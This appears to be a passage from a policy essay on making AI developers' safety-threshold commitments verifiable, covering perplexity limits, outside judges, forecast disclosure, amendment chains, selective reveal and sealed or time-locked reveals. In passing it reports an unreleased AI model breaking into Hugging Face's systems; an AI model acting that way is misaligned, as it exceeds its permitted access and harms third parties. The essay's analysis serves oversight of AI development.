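| Second company | 3,500 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

If both companies had the same limit of 0.65, the first could continue and the second would have to stop, even though their models predict equally well. Dividing the total by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens, as in the last column, removes this problem.

Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use the text. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte.

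Bits per byte doesn't solve the problem of which text to use. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's codebase than an equally capable model trained mainly on prose. If each company chose its own text, one close to the limit could pick text that is hard to predict. If everyone used the same public text, it would soon end up in training data, and scores would improve for that reason alone. A secret text held by an outside body avoids both problems, but that body would need access to every company's models.

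Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *Explained* that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Lee's figures imply that METR's time horizon rose 90-fold over the same period, from four minutes to about six hours. A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured little of this increase.

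*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A dispute over a difference of 0.01 would therefore concern about five months of progress at the earlier rate and about three weeks at the recent one. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

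Developers could solve most of these problems with enough technical work, but the other half of the proposal is further from a decision rule. Pachocki wants developers to stop at the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, two strangers who agreed that a model had reached 0.70 would have no way to decide whether its developer could continue.

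Altman and Brockman expect interpreting the standards to involve "some degree of judgment". Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The plan lacks a test version and a deadline, so companies could sign an agreement in this form and each keep its own view of when it had to stop. It would be unfair to fault an opening proposal for these omissions.

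A single developer could commit to a limit for its own next model without waiting for the rest of the industry. It could use its own text and tokenizer, and include digests of both in the commitment. Thezvi argues that the figures are useful even if nobody can compare them between companies, because the trend within one company's models matters most at first. The commitment would still need a milestone that outsiders could recognise.

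### Dangers that the rule did not foresee

A precise rule covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The invented developer's 200 questions are about laboratory work, so a model could score 20% on them and still be extremely good at breaking into computer systems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. He says that OpenAI doesn't know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 and may not be testing for it. On this view, there is a good reason to keep "significant help with serious harm" vague, because the phrase also covers dangers that nobody predicted.

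The vague wording does cover it, but it leaves the decision to the developer, which has the strongest reason to find the harm insignificant. A developer can have the wider coverage without that weakness by committing to a numerical trigger and a named judge, either of which is enough:

act if score ≥ threshold or the judge says to act

The rule needs an "or" between the numerical trigger and the judge's decision so that the judge can only add restrictions. If the rule required both, she could cancel the numerical trigger, which would make her another override.

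Suppose that the test misses 30% of dangerous models and the judge also misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. In practice the figure would be higher, because the judge will rely partly on the same test. Using both can also wrongly stop more safe models, up to 20% if each alone stops 10%.

Two strangers can't predict what the judge will decide, so this part of the rule fails the test as it stands. But they can agree on whether the judge told the developer to act, as long as the rule specifies who she is, what question she must answer and when. The form of the answer also matters. METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough to trigger action. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a low standard of proof.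 If it had required proof that the model was more likely than not to be Critical, it might not have acted on the same evidence. A rule can avoid this problem by requiring the judge to answer yes or no to a question such as "Can you rule out that the model has reached this level?"

The judge also needs information that the developer controls. METR's assessment shows that a company can give outsiders a great deal of it. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, but it had the right to redact the published report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He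 also said that Anthropic would soon report where it stands against its own policy, which means the company still judges its own compliance.

Using a judge could work even if her reasons were redacted, as long as the developer could not redact or delay her yes-or-no answer. Under the rule, a missing answer should count as a decision to act. Otherwise, a developer that expected a bad verdict could withhold the data from her until after the release.

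A developer could still pick a judge who is easy to please, or one who depends on it for most of her income. Naming her in March at least prevents it from choosing her after seeing the results. The developer also has to tell her about the role in March, not August, because a judge who looks for unforeseen dangers has to watch the run while it happens. It can keep the 50% figure secret until the reveal, but it loses little by telling everyone who the judge is in March.

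## Thresholds chosen after early results

The invented developer published its digest in March and began its training run in April, so it set its 50% threshold before the run. But by March the staff may already have had most of the evidence and a good idea of what the finished model would score. If they set the threshold well above that score, they took little risk that the model would reach it.

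### What a developer knows before a run

A timestamp dates the rule but doesn't record what the people who wrote it had already seen. They may have had results from several places:

- The previous models may have taken the same test. If the last two scored 25% and 34%, something in the low forties is a natural guess for the next.
- Developers train small pilot models to try out their data and settings before they pay for a large run, and they can test those too.
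- If the commitment names a reinforcement-learning run, the base model (the pretrained model that the run starts from) already exists.
- Once the run is under way, each interim checkpoint shows how the score is growing. A checkpoint can't influence a threshold from March, but it can influence an amendment in July.

Developers can make the most systematic forecasts from pilot runs. Suppose a developer trains three pilots with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the full run's computing power, and they score 24%, 30% and 36%. Each tenfold increase adds six points, so the full run should score about 42%. If the developer then commits to a threshold of 50%, it knows that the model must beat the trend by eight points to reach it.

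OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known forecast of this kind. The researchers fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, but the curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from the run.

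Test scores are harder to predict than loss. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It also planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future large runs. In March, a developer that did this would already have the document a reader needs to judge its threshold.

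Forecasts for a single test can be far off. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in computing power. Its forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score over a large collection of tasks, and by about 18 for scores on individual tasks. Forecasts can also fail because a trend changes. OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, so extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the next models.

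### How much a threshold restricts the developer

Suppose the developer forecasts a score of 42% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its errors follow the usual bell curve. The chance that the score reaches a threshold T is then

P(score ≥ T) = 1 − Φ((T − 42) / 3)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The last column below repeats the calculation with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an average error of about 6.

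| Threshold | Distance above the forecast | Chance of reaching it, deviation of 3 | Chance of reaching it, deviation of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 points | 0.4% | 14% |
| 45% | 3 points | 16% | 34% |
| 42% | none | 50% | 50% |

The developer could honestly commit to any of these thresholds in March, and the digests would look equally convincing. But with the narrower forecast, a developer that chose 50% would expect to have to act in about one run in 260, compared with about one in six at 45% and one in two at 42%.

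A threshold can be good even if the model is unlikely to reach it. If virologists judge that a model becomes dangerous at 50%, 50% is the right threshold, even for a model that will almost certainly score lower. Lowering it to 45% to make the developer seem to be taking a risk would only add unnecessary safeguards. A threshold far above the forecast also protects against the forecast being badly wrong, which is when protection matters most. The developer deserves credit for the virologists' judgement, but not for taking a commercial risk, because it took hardly any.

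The better a developer can forecast its next model's results, the less a threshold commitment shows about whether it was willing to be stopped. A developer with excellent pilot data takes almost no risk by committing to a 50% threshold, but it would take a real risk if it knew little about the model.

### Committing to the forecast as well

The simplest remedy is to include the forecast in the committed text. Besides the threshold, the developer would write down its expected score, the standard deviation, and the results behind both, from every pilot, earlier model and checkpoint it has tested on this or a similar test. Outsiders would learn all this at the reveal and could work out how likely it was that the developer would have to act.

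A developer could misstate its forecast to make a threshold look more likely to be reached. If it privately expected 42% but claimed 48%, with the same standard deviation of 3 points, a 50% threshold would seem to have a 25% chance of being reached. This lie is hard to repeat, because a score of 42% would be two standard deviations below the claimed forecast, and an honest forecaster would get a result that low only about 2.3% of the time. Three in a row would happen about once in 85,000 times if the errors were independent. Overstating the standard deviation is safer for a dishonest developer, because outsiders would need many more results to notice that its scores were consistently too close to its forecasts. Developers train few frontier models and often change their tests, so a useful record could take years to build up.

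Outsiders also can't easily check the data behind a forecast. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that third parties cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published for its models. An auditor with access to the training logs could check the pilot scores and make her own forecast. She would still miss a pilot that the developer kept out of the logs, just as she could miss a secret rehearsal of the whole run.

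### What medicine learned about switching

Clinical researchers have faced this problem for decades. Before a trial begins, they are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, so that they can't later pick whichever outcome happened to improve. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works in *COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time*. They took every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals and compared the outcomes in each report with those in its protocol or registry entry.

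They checked 67 trials and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. On average, trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes, which are meant to decide whether a treatment works, and 55% of their secondary outcomes. The trials also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without declaring them as new. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes.

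The team then sent a letter to the journal for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

These researchers had registered their plans publicly, so anyone could have detected the switching, but somebody still had to read 67 pairs of documents and complain. A hash commitment has the same weakness. A matching digest makes it easy to confirm that a text is old, but someone still has to compare the text with the report. A developer should therefore name a checker in March and publish the checker's comparison alongside the result.

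COMPare counted undeclared changes and did not try to establish motives. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explain how researchers can go wrong without intending to. Their example is a researcher who believes that Democrats and Republicans do better at a maths problem when it concerns a subject they care about. She gives both groups the same problem, framed as being about either health care or the military. If she finds the effect only among men, she can say that men are more ideological, and if she finds it only among women, she can offer another explanation. She runs one analysis and reports it truthfully, but with different data she would have run a different one, so the usual statistics overstate her evidence.

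A detailed decision rule closes most of these paths once the developer has committed to it, but pilot runs open the same paths before the commitment. Suppose the developer tries four tests of hazardous laboratory knowledge on its pilot models. On three of them, the trend points to a score above that of human specialists, so the staff look for flaws in the tests and find some. On the fourth, the trend points to 42%, and the staff don't look very hard for flaws. The developer then commits to the fourth test in good faith. To let outsiders see what happened, the committed text should also list the tests that the staff dropped, with their pilot results and the reasons for dropping them.

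### Three studies that changed their plans

Several machine-learning papers from 2026 disclose changes to their preregistered plans in enough detail to judge whether the changes mattered.

In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained sixty small systems, each with four linked modules, to test whether the modules learn better when each can read only its own part of a problem. The plan was to run the final tests only after all sixty systems had finished training, but the software tested each system as soon as it was done. As a result, 59 of the 60 results existed before the last system finished, and summaries of them were available to read.

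A program that compiled the results then stopped because the plan listed 1,224 cases for one test and the software had produced 2,448. The plan's figure assumed two phrasings per question, but the fixed specification called for four. Marincat corrected the figure and, 33 seconds later, started the program that gave the verdict. The results were already visible when Marincat made this change, but it was an arithmetical correction that followed from the specification regardless of the systems' scores. The main result also passed easily, since the rule required a median advantage of at least 0.25 and the two medians were about 0.85 and 0.86.

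An earlier study by Marincat is a better test of whether a threshold binds. It required a median accuracy of 0.70 on one measure, and the systems reached 0.6988. Most readers would have accepted 70%, but Marincat reported a formal failure and ran the new study on fresh data. (The new thresholds, of course, came from someone who already knew that the effect was large.)

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, studied how language models should answer when a document contradicts what they have learned. They hashed the plan for their final test at 01:28 on 8 October and an amendment at 23:02 the same day. The amendment added an improved version of their system, because they had found a scoring flaw in earlier tests, and kept the older version and all the original measures. They say they had not read any output from the final test when they amended the plan.

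After reading the scores, the researchers found that the registered scoring program kept only the first item when a model answered with a list. They report both the registered and corrected scores, and say that they made the correction afterwards. The correction raised the score of a simple comparison method from −70.2 to −40.2 and left their own system at about −29, cutting their lead from about 41 points to 11. A change that hurts the people making it is much less suspicious, but readers can only see whom it hurts if both scores are published.

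Dozens of amendments are harder to assess. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, logged 147, each with a timestamp and a one-line summary. After freezing their plan on 3 October, they chose 0.10 as the margin within which two methods count as equally good. With a stricter margin of 0.05, one of their two comparisons passes under one way of calculating the uncertainty and fails under another. They label the 0.10 result as exploratory and report predictions that failed, including a correlation they expected to be at least 0.7, which came out at −0.963. The log is good, but few readers will go through 147 entries to find the handful that could have changed a conclusion.

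### Revising the threshold for good reasons

PRML, the open format for preregistered tests, has also had to revise its own threshold. Its creator, Öztürk, had publicly set a test that the project would pass if another evaluation tool built PRML in by 1 December 2026. On 29 August, Öztürk published a correction on Manifund that moved the deadline to 1 February 2027. The project now also passes if an organisation requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, or if a customer pays for work that uses PRML. If none of this happens, the project goes into maintenance mode. The old date remains as an interim check, but no decision will be made then.

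Öztürk explains that the new date reflects the timing of pending funding decisions. Paying customers are also reasonable evidence that people want the format. But when the correction appeared, the project was already in two conversations about paid pilots, so the wider criterion added a way to pass that the project had already made some progress on. According to the correction, both changes were in an internal record before the project updated the page, but outsiders can't check when they were entered. A timestamped amendment, which the project's own software could have made in seconds, would have let them check.

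OpenAI's framework raises the same issue on a much larger scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra, an unreleased model, neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 18 August post announcing the rewrite also cited the incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

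According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, and that the changes were not solely a response to the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI as calling the 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

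OpenAI's actions since the rewrite weigh against the suspicion that it changed the threshold to suit a model that was just reaching it. The company tightened its controls, including a rule that staff must halt a process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. According to eWeek, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra, the model that had helped to prompt the rewrite, met the Critical threshold under the existing definition. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further requirements, including a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

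eWeek questions whether the next framework will make the emergency safeguards permanent. The thresholds themselves need the same scrutiny, because a new edition could demand stronger safeguards at each level and also make the levels harder to reach. Readers could tell if OpenAI published, alongside the new text, the verdict on each current model under both the old definitions and the new ones.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer headlined its coverage *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has a significant lead in a close race, so a promise to pause with this exception would seldom apply. The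 argument for the change is that pausing alone may only let less careful companies overtake a careful one.

Anthropic publishes its old policies, so anyone can see what it removed, but not what the staff expected of their next models when they made the change. If they expected a model that would soon have forced a pause, the revision looks much worse than if they thought such a model was years away. If Anthropic published a hash of its forecast with each revision and revealed the forecast later, readers could tell which they expected.

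Some thresholds are meant to change. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want their proposed common capability limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows. This is sensible, since a limit that suits today's monitoring methods may be needlessly strict once better ones exist. But a developer whose model has just reached a limit has a strong incentive to conclude that its safety techniques have improved enough to raise it. The original commitment can reduce this problem by stating what evidence would justify raising the limit and who outside the company must accept that evidence.

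### A chain of committed amendments

Making a rule impossible to correct would be worse than leaving it open to abuse, because test questions leak, marking programs have bugs, and researchers discover dangers that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. The developer therefore needs a way to amend the rule while keeping the original visible.

It can commit to each amendment in the same way as to the original, and include the previous digest in the new one:

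cₙ = H(saltₙ, cₙ₋₁, textₙ)

Here c₀ is the March commitment, c₁ the first amendment, and so on. Each text contains the complete amended rule, the reason for the change, and a list of the relevant results that its authors have seen. The developer publishes each digest in full, with a timestamp and a plain statement that it amends the one before. (Pham Van and Tran print only the first 16 of the 64 characters of their digests, too few to rule out a second file prepared to match.)

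Because c₂ depends on c₁, the developer can't secretly remove an amendment from the middle of the chain. It also can't deny that the last amendment existed, because the digest and accompanying statement were public. Outsiders would know in July that the rule had changed, but not how. The chain doesn't reveal a separate commitment that the developer never linked to it.

Suppose that the invented developer's model had scored 52%, and that the reveal produced this history:

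| Date | Rule | What its authors had seen | Verdict at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Threshold of 50% | Pilots; forecast of 42% | Add safeguards |
| 5 May | Corrects a bug in the marking program | Nothing new | Add safeguards |
| 20 July | Raises the threshold to 55% because some answers have appeared on the web | An interim checkpoint at 49% | No safeguards needed |

The May amendment doesn't change the verdict. The July amendment reverses it, and was written when it was clear that the model was about to reach 50%. The reason for the July amendment may be good, since leaked answers do raise scores. A reader can now focus on whether the leak justified the amendment, for example by asking an independent expert how much it raised the model's score.

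The developer can also state in the original rule which amendments will count. A reasonable default would let the developer make the rule stricter at any time but apply a looser version only from the next run. An outside judge who hasn't seen any scores could approve exceptions for urgent repairs. In the example, the developer would have to add the safeguards in August and could use the 55% threshold for its next model. Some changes are neither clearly stricter nor clearly looser, such as a new test that may be harder for some models and easier for others. The default should treat those changes as looser.

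### Looking at results during the run

Researchers running medical trials often check the results before the end, so that they can stop early if a treatment is clearly working or doing harm. Each extra check gives them another chance to mistake random variation for an effect. If a treatment does nothing and they check once, using the usual 5% standard, they will wrongly declare an effect 5% of the time. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result passes, they will be wrong about 14% of the time. With ten checks, this rises to about 19%.

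Statisticians solve this by fixing the number of looks in advance and demanding more evidence at the early ones. Under a common rule devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, a trial with five looks can stop at the first only if the result is about 4.56 standard errors or more from zero. The requirement falls at each look, to about 2.04 at the last, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. A separate committee usually sees the interim results instead of the researchers, so the researchers can't adjust the trial in response.

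AI developers routinely check interim checkpoints and decide when a run ends. Suppose the committed rule covers "the final checkpoint", and the model's true average is steady at 52% late in the run. The model would score below 50% on a single 200-question test about 26% of the time. The developer could test five late checkpoints and end the run at the first one that scores below 50%, and it would still have tested the final checkpoint as promised. Assuming independent errors, it has about a 78% chance of finding such a checkpoint.

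Repeated testing can also hurt an honest developer by triggering safeguards when the model's true average is below the threshold. If any checkpoint scoring 50% or more triggers the safeguards, a model with a true average of 48% has about a 31% chance of triggering them on one test and about an 84% chance over five. A developer that wants to test often can use a larger test, or set a higher threshold for the interim tests and keep 50% for the final one.

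The March text therefore also needs to state at which training steps the developer will test the model, what score at each test requires action, and how long the run will last. A developer may have good reasons to end a run early, including the caution that the threshold is supposed to encourage. The rule can allow this by using the highest score among the last three scheduled checkpoints if the developer stops early, so that a lucky low score doesn't help.

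Medical trials keep researchers away from interim results. Doing the same with AI developers would be harder and partly undesirable, because engineers need to watch a run to find faults and may need to stop it quickly if the model does something dangerous. They can do both without knowing the model's score on the test used to decide whether to release it. An outside laboratory could hold those 200 questions and give the developer only the practice set until the scheduled date. A software mistake like the one in Marincat's study would then not be enough by itself to show the developer its results early.

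## Multiple commitments, partial reveals and missing reveals

Suppose that in March the invented developer had published eight digests instead of one, for rules that were identical except for their thresholds, which ran from 20% to 90% in steps of ten. In August the model scores 47%, and the developer reveals the 50% rule and doesn't mention the other seven. The digest matches, the timestamp is genuine and the rule is precise. But the developer could have revealed a threshold above any score below 90%, so the reveal is worth no more than a threshold chosen in August.

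This trick, called selective reveal, doesn't require two texts with the same digest or any other weakness in the hash function. A laptop can prepare all eight commitments in well under a second.

### The World Cup final of 2014

Germany beat Argentina 1-0 in the 2014 World Cup final with an extra-time goal by Mario Götze. The Twitter account @FifNdhs, which claimed that FIFA was corrupt, had apparently predicted the score, the extra-time win and the scorer. *Did a Twitter account really predicted the outcome* (2014) reports that people shared each tweet at least 50,000 times.

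The account's owner had tweeted almost every possible outcome, including an Argentine win on penalties and goals by other players, and then deleted the wrong ones. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) explains that a locked account makes this easy, because strangers can't see the tweets until the owner has deleted the wrong guesses and unlocked it. Someone took a screenshot in time, but the correction got only a little over a thousand retweets. After the next final, The Guardian Nigeria (2018) reported similar allegations about an account with 41 tweets.

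The statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) pointed out in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* that Twitter can prove that someone made a prediction but not that they didn't also make different ones. He would have been impressed by tweets predicting a match if many people had shared them beforehand, or if one had predicted something as unlikely as Germany's 7-1 win over Brazil in the semi-final. A threshold is a much less specific prediction, since any score from 0 to 49.5% is below 50%. The developer therefore has to make sure that everyone knows before the run which commitment counts.

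Screenshots would help less against a dishonest developer than they did against @FifNdhs. A screenshot of a deleted tweet about Argentina obviously shows a failed prediction, but an unrevealed digest looks like any other random string, and the developer can publish it anonymously.

Making extra commitments more expensive is also unlikely to work. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) analyses a player who can send several commitments at a cost of c each. The player keeps adding commitments until the expected gain from one more is less than c. Suppose avoiding the safeguards is worth $20 million to the developer and the model has a 1% chance of scoring between 80% and 90%. The 90% digest is then worth $200,000 to the developer. A fee large enough to deter the developer from adding that digest would also discourage honest developers from committing at all.

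### One numbered commitment for each run

A better remedy is to make extra digests useless:

1. The developer's published policy names one public register and states that no commitment made elsewhere counts.
2. The developer gives the training run a number and describes it: the stage, the planned start and, for reinforcement learning, the digest of the starting weights. The run number also goes inside the hashed text.
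3. The developer declares a total, such as "commitment 1 of 1 for run 7", and signs the entry with its digital key. It can't later disown the entry, and a rival can't file one in its name.
4. The register's operator numbers all entries in order and publishes them in a log that outsiders copy, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap.
5. The developer reveals every registered commitment by a stated date, including those for runs that it cancelled. If two rules for the same run conflict, the stricter one applies.

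With these rules, nobody has to search the internet for hidden digests. The developer could still put seven more digests in the Bitcoin blockchain, but it couldn't use them. If it registered all eight, readers would see the total in March, and in August it would have to reveal the 20% rule and add the safeguards.

In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of how well AI agents forecast real events, each agent hashes the round number together with its forecasts and salt, so it can't reuse an old commitment in a new round. Someone who controlled several agents could presumably still give each a different forecast, so a register of safety thresholds needs to identify the company responsible for each entry.

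The developer could also register eight vaguely described runs, each with a different threshold, and choose in August which one to claim it had carried out. Each description therefore has to be specific enough to rule out the other seven runs. The developer must also account for every registered run, whether or not it took place.

### Counting every start

Researchers who audit scientific claims face a similar problem. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests whether an AI research agent's result depended on its experiments. The auditor gives fresh agents the same starting information but not the experimental findings, and checks whether any of them can match the result. In two audits based on real data, all 96 attempts failed, which supports with 99% confidence the claim that a fresh attempt would succeed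 less than 4.7% of the time.

A claimant could undermine this test by running many audits and reporting only the best. If each fresh attempt had a 5% chance of success, all 96 attempts would still fail about 0.7% of the time. A claimant that secretly ran 100 audits would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one clean result.

The protocol therefore counts an audit as soon as it starts. Even an audit that fails or is never finished uses up part of an error budget, the total allowance for false positives that the researchers fix in advance. Timeouts, invalid answers and technical faults also stay in the record. In one audit, the researchers could use only 59 of 60 pairs in a side check because some protected data had changed, so they reported that part of the audit as incomplete.

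A threshold commitment should count from the day the developer registers it. Otherwise the developer could see an interim checkpoint reach 52%, cancel the run, and start a nearly identical one with a threshold of 60%. The register would then show only the successful second attempt.

Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to anchor the records before each audit begins, so that outsiders can notice a missing one. They ran their own audits locally and issued no formal certificates, so the ledger has not yet been tested against a claimant who was trying to hide something.

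### Commitments that nobody opens

A developer with a single registered commitment can still refuse to reveal it. Missing reveals are common among people who publish hashed predictions for fun. In *A sealed prediction*, Quirinus_Quirrell posted a SHA-1 digest on LessWrong in January 2011 and promised an article about the prediction at an unspecified later date. Other users copied the digest into their comments so that the author couldn't change it. Nearly eight years later, a commenter noted that the author had never revealed the text. The commenter had seen many hashed predictions but no reveals, and said a successful one would be about as impressive as a winning lottery ticket.

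Economists have argued that silence should count as bad news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie about them. If he withholds anything, buyers assume it is very bad, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument about product quality in a paper on warranties the same year.

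Suppose that five developers have each registered one commitment. Outsiders know that the models finished 20 points below their thresholds, 10 below, exactly on them, 10 above and 20 above, but not which model is which. The argument then runs as follows:

- If everyone stays silent, outsiders assume the average, which is exactly on the threshold. The developers at 20 and 10 points below can improve their reputations by revealing.
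- The other three average 10 points above, so the developer exactly on its threshold now gains by revealing.
- The last two average 15 points above, so the developer at 10 above reveals as well.
- Only the developer at 20 points above is still silent, and everyone can work out its result.

Milgrom's conclusion depends on communication being free, the salesman being unable to misreport, and buyers being able to detect when he is withholding something. A hash commitment prevents the developer from misreporting its threshold, but not its score. Outsiders can detect withholding only if they know how many commitments exist, so the declared total matters. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when the audience doesn't know whether the other side has any information. Without a register, outsiders are in a similar position because they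 can't tell a hidden failure from a commitment that never existed.

People also infer less from silence than they should in theory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple disclosure game. Players with private information revealed it only when it was favourable. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what had been withheld. The public would get very little such feedback about AI developers, which train only a few frontier models a year.

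A developer may also stay silent for innocent reasons. It may have cancelled the run before testing anything, or its lawyers may have forbidden disclosure during a lawsuit. The text may describe a test in enough detail to help someone build a weapon. The more common these reasons are, the weaker silence is as evidence that the model reached its threshold. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of reaching its threshold, and that developers whose models reach it stay silent 80% of the time. If developers whose models do not reach it stay silent only 5% of the time, a silent developer's model has an 80% chance of having reached its threshold. If they stay silent 40% of the time, that chance is only 33%.

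A developer can avoid this guesswork by stating in March that a missed reveal will count as reaching the threshold. It would then have to add the safeguards whatever its reason for missing the reveal. An outside judge could read the sealed text and then grant exceptions for cancelled runs and court orders.

### Reveals that don't depend on the developer

A fixed reveal date tells outsiders when silence becomes a breach, but the developer can still miss it. George's *Sealed predictions* describes a web service that makes the reveal automatically. The user writes a claim and sets a date. The service publishes a salted hash and stores the claim in encrypted form. On the date, it decrypts the claim, checks it against the hash and publishes it with the salt. Users can't delete claims, which stops them from making many similar ones and keeping only those that came true. George acknowledges that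 he could decrypt the claims early, and an outside content filter also sees each one before encryption.

A developer would more likely use escrow, in which a law firm or auditor holds the sealed file and publishes it on the agreed date. The escrow agent should hash the file on the day it arrives and check that the hash matches the registered digest. Otherwise the developer could hand over a blank file. The contract should also require the agent to publish the file even if the developer objects.

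Time-lock encryption can replace the agent with a long calculation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard method in 1996. The developer multiplies two secret primes to get n, and encrypts the file with a key derived from

2^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. Every step needs the result of the one before, so buying more computers doesn't help.

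With the toy primes 7 and 11, n is 77. For t = 10, an outsider starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The developer knows the primes, so it can divide 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and compute 2^4 = 16 directly.

At a million squarings a second, a puzzle meant to last 150 days needs about 13 trillion squarings. A chip ten times as fast would finish in 15 days. Someone also has to start the calculation in March and keep it running, and they learn whether the file matches the digest only when it finishes.

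In another form of time-lock encryption, a group of independent organisations jointly publishes a new key at fixed times. The developer encrypts its file so that only the key for 31 August will open it. George considered encryption of this general kind for his service but judged it too immature.

| Method | Who could open the file early | What could prevent the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The developer | The developer refuses |
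| Escrow | The agent | The agent loses the file, gives in to the developer or obeys a court order |
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone with much faster hardware | Nobody does the calculation, or the developer encrypted the wrong file |
| Group that publishes keys | Enough members acting together | Too many members shut down, or the developer encrypted the wrong file |

Escrow seems the most practical choice for a developer that already has an outside auditor. A developer that doesn't want to rely on one escrow agent can split the file among several by secret sharing. However, the agents must hold every registered file. If they hold only the 50% rule, they will publish it on time and make the selective reveal look more legitimate.

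### Revealing one clause at a time

A developer may want to publish its biology threshold in August but keep its cybersecurity threshold secret, perhaps because that clause describes an unrepaired weakness. It can do this if it hashes the clauses separately in March and combines them in a Merkle tree, like the ones that transparency logs use for their entries. With four clauses, each has its own salt:

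ℓᵢ = H(saltᵢ, clauseᵢ)

c = H(H(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), H(ℓ₃, ℓ₄))

To reveal only the biology threshold, say clause 1, the developer reveals that clause and its salt, along with ℓ₂ and the combined hash of ℓ₃ and ℓ₄. A checker can then recompute c without seeing the other three clauses. Since ℓ₂ is now public, clause 2 needs a salt that is still secret.

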